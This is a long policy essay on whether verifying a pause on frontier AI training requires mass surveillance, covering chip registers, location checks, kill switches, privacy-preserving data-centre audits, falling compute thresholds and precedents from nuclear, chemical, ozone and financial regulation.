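The biggest AI installations are hard to hide because they need so much hardware and electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that Colossus, the most powerful one in March 2025, had $7 billion of hardware and used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the paper's trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that training a frontier model would take a five-gigawatt site by 2028.

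Outsiders can find such datacenters without special legal powers. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI maps them from satellite images, building permits and other local records. Satellite images show the building and its cooling equipment, but not who rents the machines or what the machines are computing.

The chips are also easy to trace at their source. *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that a single Dutch company makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

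### What each check reveals

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to govern AI through its hardware: controlling where the hardware goes and changing its design. The first includes sales registers and inspections, neither of which requires new technology.

Officials can learn from a register who bought chips and how many, but not what the buyers do with them. Plan A's register would first cover companies that had bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Within a year it would cover any company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, which Hamamoto puts at about 2,800 H100s. Officials would be unable to trace about 1% of chip sales. The planners expect satellite images to reveal half of those chips, and governments would offer cash and an amnesty to holders of the rest.

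If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the total, the remaining 0.5% is 1.4 million chips, which could train a model of 2026 quality in a few days. Plan A would not prevent this. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the planners expect a secret project to fall behind because the open projects would have far more computing power. A private citizen could not hide a million chips, so spying on private citizens would do nothing to reduce that 0.5%.

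Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips and compare them with the register. To learn what the chips are doing, they need records or measurements. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and the chip-hours it used. In its example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, think the basic method would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The public would see only totals, but the sample log identifies the user behind each job, so a law would have to restrict what auditors could copy or keep.

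A location check can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. An official can tell from this that a chip has left the country, but not who is using it or for what. The check hardly invades anyone's privacy when the chip is in a data centre, but on a laptop it would track the owner.

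### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Remote halting gives an authority much more power. In the usual design, a chip stops unless it receives a fresh digital permit at regular intervals, so the authority can end a computation without learning anything about it.

In August 2025 David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a blog post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* American legislators had proposed compulsory location checks on exported chips, and Chinese officials had just questioned the company about suspected backdoors. Reber argued that hackers and hostile states could exploit any built-in means of disabling a chip. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that had a built-in way for officials to read messages. The government abandoned it after researchers found flaws. Reber also rejected the comparison with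 the feature that lets people wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can leave it off.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers would be reluctant to buy chips that Washington could turn off. But Reber's security argument is sound, because the more the economy relies on AI, the more damage an attacker could do by turning off the chips. Buterin's proposal to require permits from three international bodies makes it harder for any one body to keep chips running improperly, but it also makes an accidental shutdown more likely. If each body had an independent 1% chance of failing to issue a permit in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be about 3%.

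Supporters of chip controls can answer that a location check does not require an off switch, so the objection does not apply to every change in a chip's design. Plan A would also put halting software only on chips in secure data centres, not on everyone's graphics card. That limits the number of machines an attacker could disable, though they would be the most important ones. The risk seems worth taking only for a treaty between rivals who have no better way of enforcing it, because a government could enforce a domestic law with a court order and a visit to the data centre.

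### Proof without reading the data

A harder problem is to prove that a data centre is serving customers and not training a forbidden model, without letting inspectors read the customers' conversations. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a solution based on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to recover the data. The check would proceed as follows:

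1. Devices on every cable into and out of the data centre compute hashes of the traffic.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the company keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
4. The company sends that data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and checks it against the agreed rules.
5. The inspector gets the result in a format agreed beforehand and sees nothing else.

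*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because repeated calculations and cross-checks would expose a false result. This answers much of the complaint about Plan A's optical taps, since a foreign inspector would receive fingerprints rather than readable text. But the secure facility would still handle some people's conversations, and a government that controlled both the cables and the facility could replace the hashing devices with ones that copied everything.

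Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for the facility. They let a company prove mathematically, without disclosing the data, that it ran an approved program. But producing them is slow. In one test on tiny models, it took more than a million times as long as the original calculation. If inspectors demanded proof for only one output in a billion, the extra work would be about 0.1% of the total. For long conversations, though, current methods could require thousands of times more work.

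Nobody has yet shown that such a system works in a large data centre whose owner is trying to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes, even on pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The planners expect the equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* is more doubtful, especially if a cheating government could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power unilaterally. Libertarians should worry more about that recommendation than about the cable devices, because intelligence agencies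 don't usually work under published terms as treaty inspectors do.

All of these methods apply to data centres, and most can protect users' privacy reasonably well. This is a good answer to the claim that a pause needs total surveillance now, but it holds only as long as dangerous training needs a data centre.

### The shrinking computer

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A limit on computing power that is adequate this year will therefore permit much more capable models in a few years.

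Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several laws have used. Suppose one AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. The run then takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 8,000 chip-years. That could mean 8,000 chips for a year or 32,000 for three months. (The draft treaty's timings assume chips running at full speed, about two and a half times faster.) After four years of sixfold gains, the same capability would need

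8,000 / 6⁴ = 8,000 / 1,296 ≈ 6 chip-years.

At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the cost would fall from about $140 million to about $110,000, even if chips got no better or cheaper. Six chips with their cooling use about as much electricity as a home car charger, so neither a satellite nor a power company would detect them. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 chips without registering them, and those could finish the run in under five months. The run would still be illegal without approval, because it would take about 8 × 10²² operations and the treaty requires approval above 10²². But inspectors would have no easy way to know about it.

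The starting point may also be lower than most planners thought. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish wants regulators to apply their rules to large developers from 10²⁵ operations. If a model needs 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, the requirement starts at 800 chip-years and reaches each later figure about 15 months sooner.

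McCandlish's proposal is a small example of what critics predict, because its threshold would fall as the technology improves. It would not yet spread surveillance to ordinary people, since it would apply only to large AI companies and 800 chip-years is still far beyond a hobbyist. A fixed threshold also catches more models as companies grow. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model it estimated to be above 10²⁶ operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The true numbers may be lower, because McCandlish said, according to IT之家, that outsiders have generally overestimated the computing power Anthropic uses for training.

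On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models could exclude the company's most powerful ones. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If better methods had since cut that to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. The correction is fair, but with methods improving sixfold a year, it changes the date only by months.

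The calculation has larger uncertainties. Nobody knows how many operations an AI capable of causing a catastrophe would take. If it needs a thousand times more than a 2026 model, inspectors gain almost four years. Some efficiency improvements may also work only in very large runs, so a small cluster might not benefit from the full sixfold rate. On the other hand, Sastry and colleagues warn that narrow models with dangerous capabilities may already need little computing power. Controls on data centres would miss those models even if efficiency improved slowly.

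### Phones, gaming cards and scattered machines

Howard feared that people would get around any limit by pooling ordinary hardware. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model. Small chips waste most of their power in such a network because they have little memory and must wait for data from one another. Alexander thinks the Chinese government could just about assemble that many devices, but not secretly. He reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that run used specialised AI chips.

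These figures are reassuring about today's frontier, but less so about a fixed level of capability. If the world has eight billion phones and computers, 5% to 10% is 400 to 800 million devices, but after four years of sixfold yearly gains, the same result would need only about 300,000 to 600,000. If all the gains worked on scattered machines, a decentralised run at 0.1% of today's frontier scale could also match a current frontier model in just under four years' time, though slow connections between the machines make that assumption generous. Alexander's answer is for 2026 and could change in later years.

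Alexander concedes that restrictions on new phones and laptops might become necessary. They would start if consumer computing power were on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments could cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Either rule would bind manufacturers without monitoring their customers, so for a libertarian, redesigning chips is much better than inspecting homes. But chips that block certain calculations also limit what people can do with their own property, and the block may not work for long. Nvidia similarly slowed cryptocurrency mining on some gaming cards in 2021, and miners had defeated the limit by the following year. A redesign also wouldn't affect the billions of devices people already own.

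### Slowing the research

A pause might also slow the efficiency trend itself, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on the same scarce chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *λ* measures how much extra experiments help. *A* can grow exponentially if *E* does. If governments freeze *E*, *A* still grows, but by a smaller and smaller percentage each year.

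Suppose that *β* is 1 and that *A* is growing at a sixfold annual rate when the freeze begins. *A* then rises by the same amount each year, and after four years it is 1 + 4 ln 6 ≈ 8.2 times as high. Without the freeze, continued sixfold growth would make it 1,296 times as high. The table gives the chip-years that a 10²⁶-operation capability would need in each case. Each figure is also the number of chips that could finish the run in a year, which is roughly the size of the cluster an inspector would have to find.

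| Years from now | Chip-years if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Chip-years if governments freeze experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 220 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 37 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 6 | 980 |
| 5 | 1 | 800 |

This is probably too favorable to advocates of a pause. The equation has no separate term for the researchers, and AI research systems may learn more from each experiment. Governments would have to limit experiments as well as large training runs, so inspectors would need logs like the ones Dean and Larsen propose. But even a partial slowdown would make a large difference. After four years at a threefold rate, the run would still need about 100 chip-years.

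Plan A would give up some of this advantage by making companies publish their methods. A second reply to backslashN pointed out that a secret project could use every published improvement and concluded that the pause "cannot last as long". The draft treaty's ban on such research would let inspectors ignore small computers for longer.

### If the window closes

Alexander accepts this limit. In his account of Plan A, an agreement between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. This is one reason he sets a limit of a decade or two. The planners also calculate that a government hiding 1.5% of the world's chips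 would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead.

A decade is plausible if the danger is a superintelligence that needs far more computing power than any 2026 model and if governments also slow research. If a model only somewhat better than today's is dangerous enough, the sixfold trend would allow perhaps three or four years before the necessary cluster was too small to find. The plan is also less time-limited than Alexander's description suggests, because according to 80,000 Hours it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The window would then end with the danger still in place, which is when the politicians in charge would be most tempted to extend the monitoring.

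They would have three options, all unattractive. They could inspect small clusters in universities and private firms, and later gaming computers, which would make Haldar's prediction largely correct. They could suppress research on efficiency, as the draft treaty would from the start. Or they could let the ban lapse and rely on better defences of the kind that Buterin, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, perhaps with the help of safer AI built during the pause. The necessity argument is therefore fairly strong against a permanent ban on a fixed level of capability, but weak against a pause of several years confined to large data centres.

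A legislature could make that choice in advance. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reconsidering which hardware to cover. A law could instead set a fixed floor, for instance by forbidding inspectors to monitor anyone with fewer than 100 chips, however efficient training became. At a sixfold rate, a year-long run of the kind in the table would need fewer than 100 chips after about two and a half years. The floor would protect private computing only if the legislature would accept the ban failing at that point.

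## What earlier treaties, regulators and emergencies became

A floor of 100 chips would protect people only as long as later governments kept it, and critics of AI safety governance expect them to lower it at the first crisis. Governments have held powers over uranium, nerve gas, medicines and bank accounts for decades, so there is a record of how such powers grew and which ended.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

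"One World or None", the slogan Thiel objects to, was also the title of a one-dollar paperback that atomic scientists published in 1946 and that sold 100,000 copies. In it, Albert Einstein argued for "a supranational organization" that could stop any country from waging war, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. At the time, fear of a surveillance state could also be a reason to want a world government. The chemist Harold Urey predicted that the arms race would put Americans under a military dictatorship, with secret police hunting for spies, long before any bombs fell, according to a review in Time's *Science* pages.

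The Federation of American Scientists, which published the book, later changed its mind about the need for world government. In *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), a preface to a new edition, Ivan Oelrich credits Urey with foreseeing the fear and secrecy that the bomb would bring. But he calls the book's title quaintly anachronistic and writes that world government "is not necessary to address nuclear dangers".

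*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the State Department plan usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that a simple ban on bombs, policed by inspectors, would fail. Most of the steps towards a nuclear power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended. Guarding one uranium-enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take about 300 people, who would question staff of every rank as well as read the meters. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists, and probably students, worked. The five consultants who wrote the report thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

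This is close to the necessity argument, though it came from people who wanted international control. They proposed to avoid most of the surveillance by changing who owned the material. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Anyone else's uranium mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector would only have to find it. Countries could still run small research reactors under licence. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in.

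Barnard and colleagues also warned against giving the Authority more work than security required, because centralisation might make "the price of security seem too high". They would have spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have their own. The Authority would have had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work but at most a token guard and no army. That is far less power than a world state would have, though a libertarian would still object to the confiscation of mines. The draft AI treaty's ban on some research similarly trades some freedom for security.

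Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment, and individuals might face trial on the principles used at Nuremberg. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the consultants had relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that the Soviet Union would also have had to submit to a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States gave up little until later and could abandon the process with little loss. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed nearly the reverse. Countries would destroy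 all atomic bombs within three months, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto.

In the final vote, at the end of December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's papers which show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection that November. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, since by the middle of 1946 the American government had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

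The attempt to control atomic weapons after the Second World War is a strong test of Thiel's theory that people frightened of Armageddon will accept a world state. Atomic bombs had just destroyed two cities, and the only country that had the bomb offered, on conditions, to give it up. Governments still refused. *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and recommends designing AI agreements that make it easier for them to do so. A libertarian would regard the same reluctance as a safeguard worth keeping, but it also allowed the number of atomic bombs to grow from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

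### Three treaties that governments accepted

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies the plan's history to AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments have tried such enforcement several times since the plan failed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the Montreal Protocol on gases that destroy the ozone layer in 1989, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

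| Regime | What inspectors may do | Who enforces it | What it achieved | What people or countries gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Survey any country for uranium, run dangerous plants, license the rest | The Authority and the United Nations, with no veto | Nothing | Ownership of uranium, national control of nuclear plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Visit declared nuclear sites, and in most countries take samples elsewhere at short notice | The Security Council, where five nuclear powers have vetoes | Nine nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than many expected | The right of most countries to build a bomb |
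| Chemical Weapons Convention | Visit declared plants, and search any site if another member demands it | Members jointly, and the Security Council in grave cases | Destruction of all 72,000 declared tonnes by 2023 | Some secrecy for chemical companies |
| Montreal Protocol | Nothing, as countries report their own figures | Members, through trade limits and aid | An end to about 99% of production and use of the main gases | The freedom to make or buy those gases |

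The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks compliance with the first of these treaties. It covers the whole world with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the consultants of 1946 wanted for a single plant, and it gives less assurance than those consultants hoped for. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. Six years later the agency's members agreed on a protocol that lets inspectors go beyond declared sites. This sort of growth after a crisis fits the ratchet argument, but the protocol binds only countries that accept it, and Argentina, Brazil and Egypt had still not accepted it in 2025.

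The agency's weakness has caused more trouble than its strength. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it today, partly because of the treaty, though American promises to defend allies probably mattered as much. The treaty's least libertarian feature is its inequality. It let the five countries that had tested bombs by 1967 keep them, and the same five hold vetoes on the UN Security Council. The capture argument applies to countries too, since a similar agreement on AI could let the leading ones keep what they forbid to others.

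Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a search of any place in another member's territory on as little as twelve hours' notice. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. In the United States, inspectors need a warrant if the owner of a site refuses to admit them.

Federal prosecutors used the American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door and letterbox of her husband's lover. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant a weapons law to cover a local assault. The case supports the libertarian fear that officials will stretch treaty powers to cover private life, but it also shows a court stopping them. An international council with no court above it would lack that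 check.

The Montreal Protocol is a fair test of Bryan Caplan's scenario in which a world government grows out of a global environmental agency. A two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can tighten the schedule for cutting a gas the treaty already covers, even for countries that voted against the change. In practice, members have decided by consensus. The treaty's purpose did grow in 2016, when members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, which barely affect the ozone layer but warm the climate. Yet after nearly four decades it has no inspectors or police, and any member can leave with a year's notice.

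### Does Washington regulate the world's drugs and reactors?

Thiel cites regulators rather than treaties. He told Ross Douthat in 2025 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in effect regulates medicines everywhere, because other countries defer to it, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does the same for nuclear power stations. He said nobody could build a new kind of small reactor in Argentina because people would not trust the Argentine regulators.

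Governments evidently don't need Washington's approval to build reactors. Argentina is a poor counterexample, because it began building a small reactor of its own design, CAREM, in 2014 under its own regulator, and money troubles repeatedly stopped the work. China put a small modular reactor into commercial service in December 2023. The International Energy Agency reported in January 2025 that construction had begun on 52 reactors worldwide since 2017, of which 25 were Chinese designs and 23 Russian.

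In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel*, Thiel also argues that the United States stopped building reactors because India's 1974 bomb test, which used foreign reactor technology, taught Americans that civilian reactors lead to weapons. He believes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real job is to prevent this, and that it has approved basically no reactor designs in almost 50 years. The commission opened in January 1975, after the test, but President Nixon had proposed separating nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion in 1973. The commission has also certified several designs since 1997. One of them, the AP1000, was generating power in China in 2018, five years before the first American one.

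The complaint about cost is much better founded. The two AP1000 reactors in Georgia cost more than twice their original budget. In 2016, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared reactor construction costs in seven countries and found that they had risen steeply in the United States but fallen in South Korea. In a reply to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, a reader argues that today's reactors are so close to weapons technology partly because they descend from military ones, and blames regulation for keeping safer designs off the market. If the reader is right, a cautious regulator can entrench the danger it was meant to reduce. This is a good argument against badly designed AI licensing, but it has little to do with world government.

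The FDA's power abroad comes from the size of the American market. Its former head Margaret Hamburg explained in *Peggy Hamburg with David Relman* (2017) that 80% of the active ingredients in American medicines came from overseas, so the agency had to work abroad to protect Americans. A factory in China that sells nothing to the United States can ignore the FDA. Other countries also make their own decisions. Britain authorised the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine nine days before the FDA did. In 1960 the FDA held back thalidomide while doctors in Europe prescribed it to pregnant women. Thousands of their babies were born with damaged limbs. Americans escaped most of that disaster because countries had different rules, which supports both the exit argument and drug regulation.

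Thiel objected to the FDA before he became interested in the Antichrist. At a conference reported by Fortune (2015), he complained that it was too hard to get a new drug approved. He wanted patients to be free to buy a drug that was 90% as effective for a tenth of the price. The loss of that freedom is real, and people in a country with stricter rules than its neighbours can feel and measure it.

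### Bank accounts after 2001

At the same event, Thiel said that financial regulation might make it impossible to build PayPal today, according to Fortune. The record of financial regulation is much closer to what critics of AI governance predict.

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, when the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. That would be more than $75,000 in today's money, but the threshold has never risen, so inflation has brought far more people under the rule without anyone voting for it. A fixed limit on training compute would likewise cover more developers over time.

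The Patriot Act, which became law six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, required banks to verify every new customer's identity and more kinds of business to monitor suspicious payments. Financial firms filed about 200,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2001 and 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Most people named in these reports never find out, because the law forbids banks from telling them.

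The rules also came to serve more purposes. The Financial Action Task Force, the group of governments that sets them worldwide, began in 1989 with drug money, then added terrorism in 2001 and weapons proliferation later. It has no treaty and no police, but foreign banks avoid countries on its blacklist. A 2010 American law threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American customers. More than 100 governments then signed agreements to cooperate, and they went on to build a similar system among themselves. The European Union ordered the SWIFT payments network to cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022.

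In February 2022 the Canadian government declared an emergency over truck drivers blockading central Ottawa, and told banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The banks could comply within days because they already knew who their customers were. The government ended the emergency after nine days, and a federal judge ruled in 2024 that declaring it had been unlawful. By then the accounts had been unfrozen for almost two years, but anyone thinking of joining a protest had learned that the government could freeze their account.

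Congress set 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them briefly and then made 14 permanent. It kept an expiry date for the other two, which both lapsed in March 2020. One was the power to demand business records, which the National Security Agency had used to collect the telephone records of most Americans. It lapsed only after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme in 2013, an appeals court had ruled it unlawful and Congress had banned bulk collection. An expiry date forces legislators to vote, but they may well vote to keep the power, especially if its use is secret.

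The US government has also retreated from some financial surveillance. A 2021 law made most small American companies report who owned them, and the Treasury exempted them all in March 2025. That reversal is small compared with fifty years of growth in financial surveillance.

### Counting emergencies

A few examples can't show how often emergency powers outlast the emergency. Researchers have assembled larger samples, though few of them measure that directly.

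Nine out of ten national constitutions contain emergency clauses. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt and their co-author Khesali, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 of them, or 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own rules, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Most declarations were lawful by this measure, but the law may have allowed governments a great deal. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) found signs that constitutional limits restrained even governments that had taken power in military coups.

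In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) tested whether emergency powers work. They studied natural disasters because no government causes an earthquake in order to gain power. They found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die. Their data cover 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how easily a government can declare an emergency and on what it gains by doing so, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared deaths, allowing for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government.

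The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. In severe disasters, generous emergency powers were also associated with more abuse, such as torture and political imprisonment. Whether a government had declared an emergency made no clear difference, so the explanation may instead be that countries with generous clauses tend to have worse governments for reasons the analysis misses. Even so, the finding undermines the usual excuse for broad powers, that they save lives.

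The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney came closer to testing the ratchet. They followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times. If the ordinary risk were 4% a year, for instance, the risk during an emergency would be 7%. Some of this increase probably reflects leaders' plans rather than the effect of the emergency, since a leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Democracy did not erode in most of the emergencies.

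V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, tracked the pandemic responses of 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. It looked for discrimination, violent enforcement, restrictions on the media or parliament, and emergency measures without a time limit. For 2020, it recorded major violations of democratic standards in nine democracies, moderate violations in 23 other democracies, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. A related V-Dem study found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths from Covid-19.

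These data stop too early to show which governments gave the powers back, but national records show that many did. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as the act provided. Thailand ended its emergency decree in the autumn of 2022 after extending it many times. Even China shut down its national travel-tracking app that December, although earlier in the year officials in Zhengzhou had turned people's health codes red to keep them from protesting about frozen bank deposits. Hungary is the clearest exception. In May 2022, Viktor Orbán's government replaced its pandemic emergency with a new one, justified by the war in Ukraine, and went on ruling by decree.

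This record is more hopeful than the one in finance, probably because everyone could see lockdowns and nearly everyone disliked them. Bank identity checks bother most customers for a few minutes. Limits on AI chips would be more like those checks. Hardly anyone would notice them in daily life, so voters would put little pressure on a government to remove them.

### Three treaties and one metal

None of the three treaties turned into a world government, but three cases are too few to show that the risk is low. If each treaty had an independent 63% chance of becoming one, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of them did, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. By the usual statistical standard, their record therefore rules out only a risk above about 63% per treaty. Ruling out a 5% risk would take 59 such treaties without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The true risk is surely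 far below 63%, but the reasons for thinking so come mainly from how the treaties work rather than from their number.

The sample is also biased towards mild treaties. Governments signed these three partly because they granted limited powers, and rejected the Baruch Plan, so nobody knows what an authority that owned the world's uranium would have become. The treaties are fair evidence about an inspectorate for large data centres, but much weaker evidence about the draft treaty on superintelligence, which would grant far broader powers. Critics choose their cases too, and a survey that began with bank secrecy would look bleaker than one that began with the ozone layer.

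Zaidi and Dafoe treat the history of 1946, though rich, as a single observation, and they list several ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Private companies lead its development, it is already in use throughout the economy, and its hazards are harder to see than a ruined city. Compliance is also harder to check. A country with enough bombs to retaliate after an attack gains little from building more, but there may be no comparable point with AI, so the temptation to cheat could last longer.

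Barnard and colleagues knew that their plan depended on bombs needing uranium, which is scarce enough to monitor. They admitted that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. AI chips are at least as traceable as uranium for now, but as training grows more efficient, the hardware needed for a given capability will become steadily more common and harder to track.

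Financial regulation may be a better precedent for governing AI than uranium controls. Money, like computing, is a general-purpose tool that passes through private companies, and nearly everyone uses it for innocent reasons. Governments monitor it by making those companies identify and report on their customers, and cloud-computing firms could do the same.

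## How governments have used power over AI since 2023

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreigner who rented their computers to train a large AI model. The rules would also require foreign resellers of American cloud services to record each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

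### An order that lasted fifteen months

The order also required AI developers to report to the government, but it did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report its training plans, its safety tests and how it protected the model's weights (its trained parameters). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone with a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and capacity. A cluster that size needs about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, so hobbyists had nothing to report.

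Congress had passed no law on AI safety, so Biden relied on older powers. He required the developers' reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry towards military needs, and based the cloud rules on a 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds whenever it thought necessary, and anyone who accepted the ratchet argument would have expected it to lower them.

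Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent rules it had proposed under the order. In May his administration also rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports country by country and put some model weights under export control.

Governments can evidently give up powers over AI, but these reversals are only modest evidence against the ratchet. This programme had little time to acquire the staff and clients who, in Robert Higgs's account, defend such powers, and a president who had campaigned against it ended it with one signature. Trump also told Congress in *House Document 119-28* that the emergency behind the cloud rules "remains in effect", so a later president could use it again.

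### Chips for China and a licence for the world

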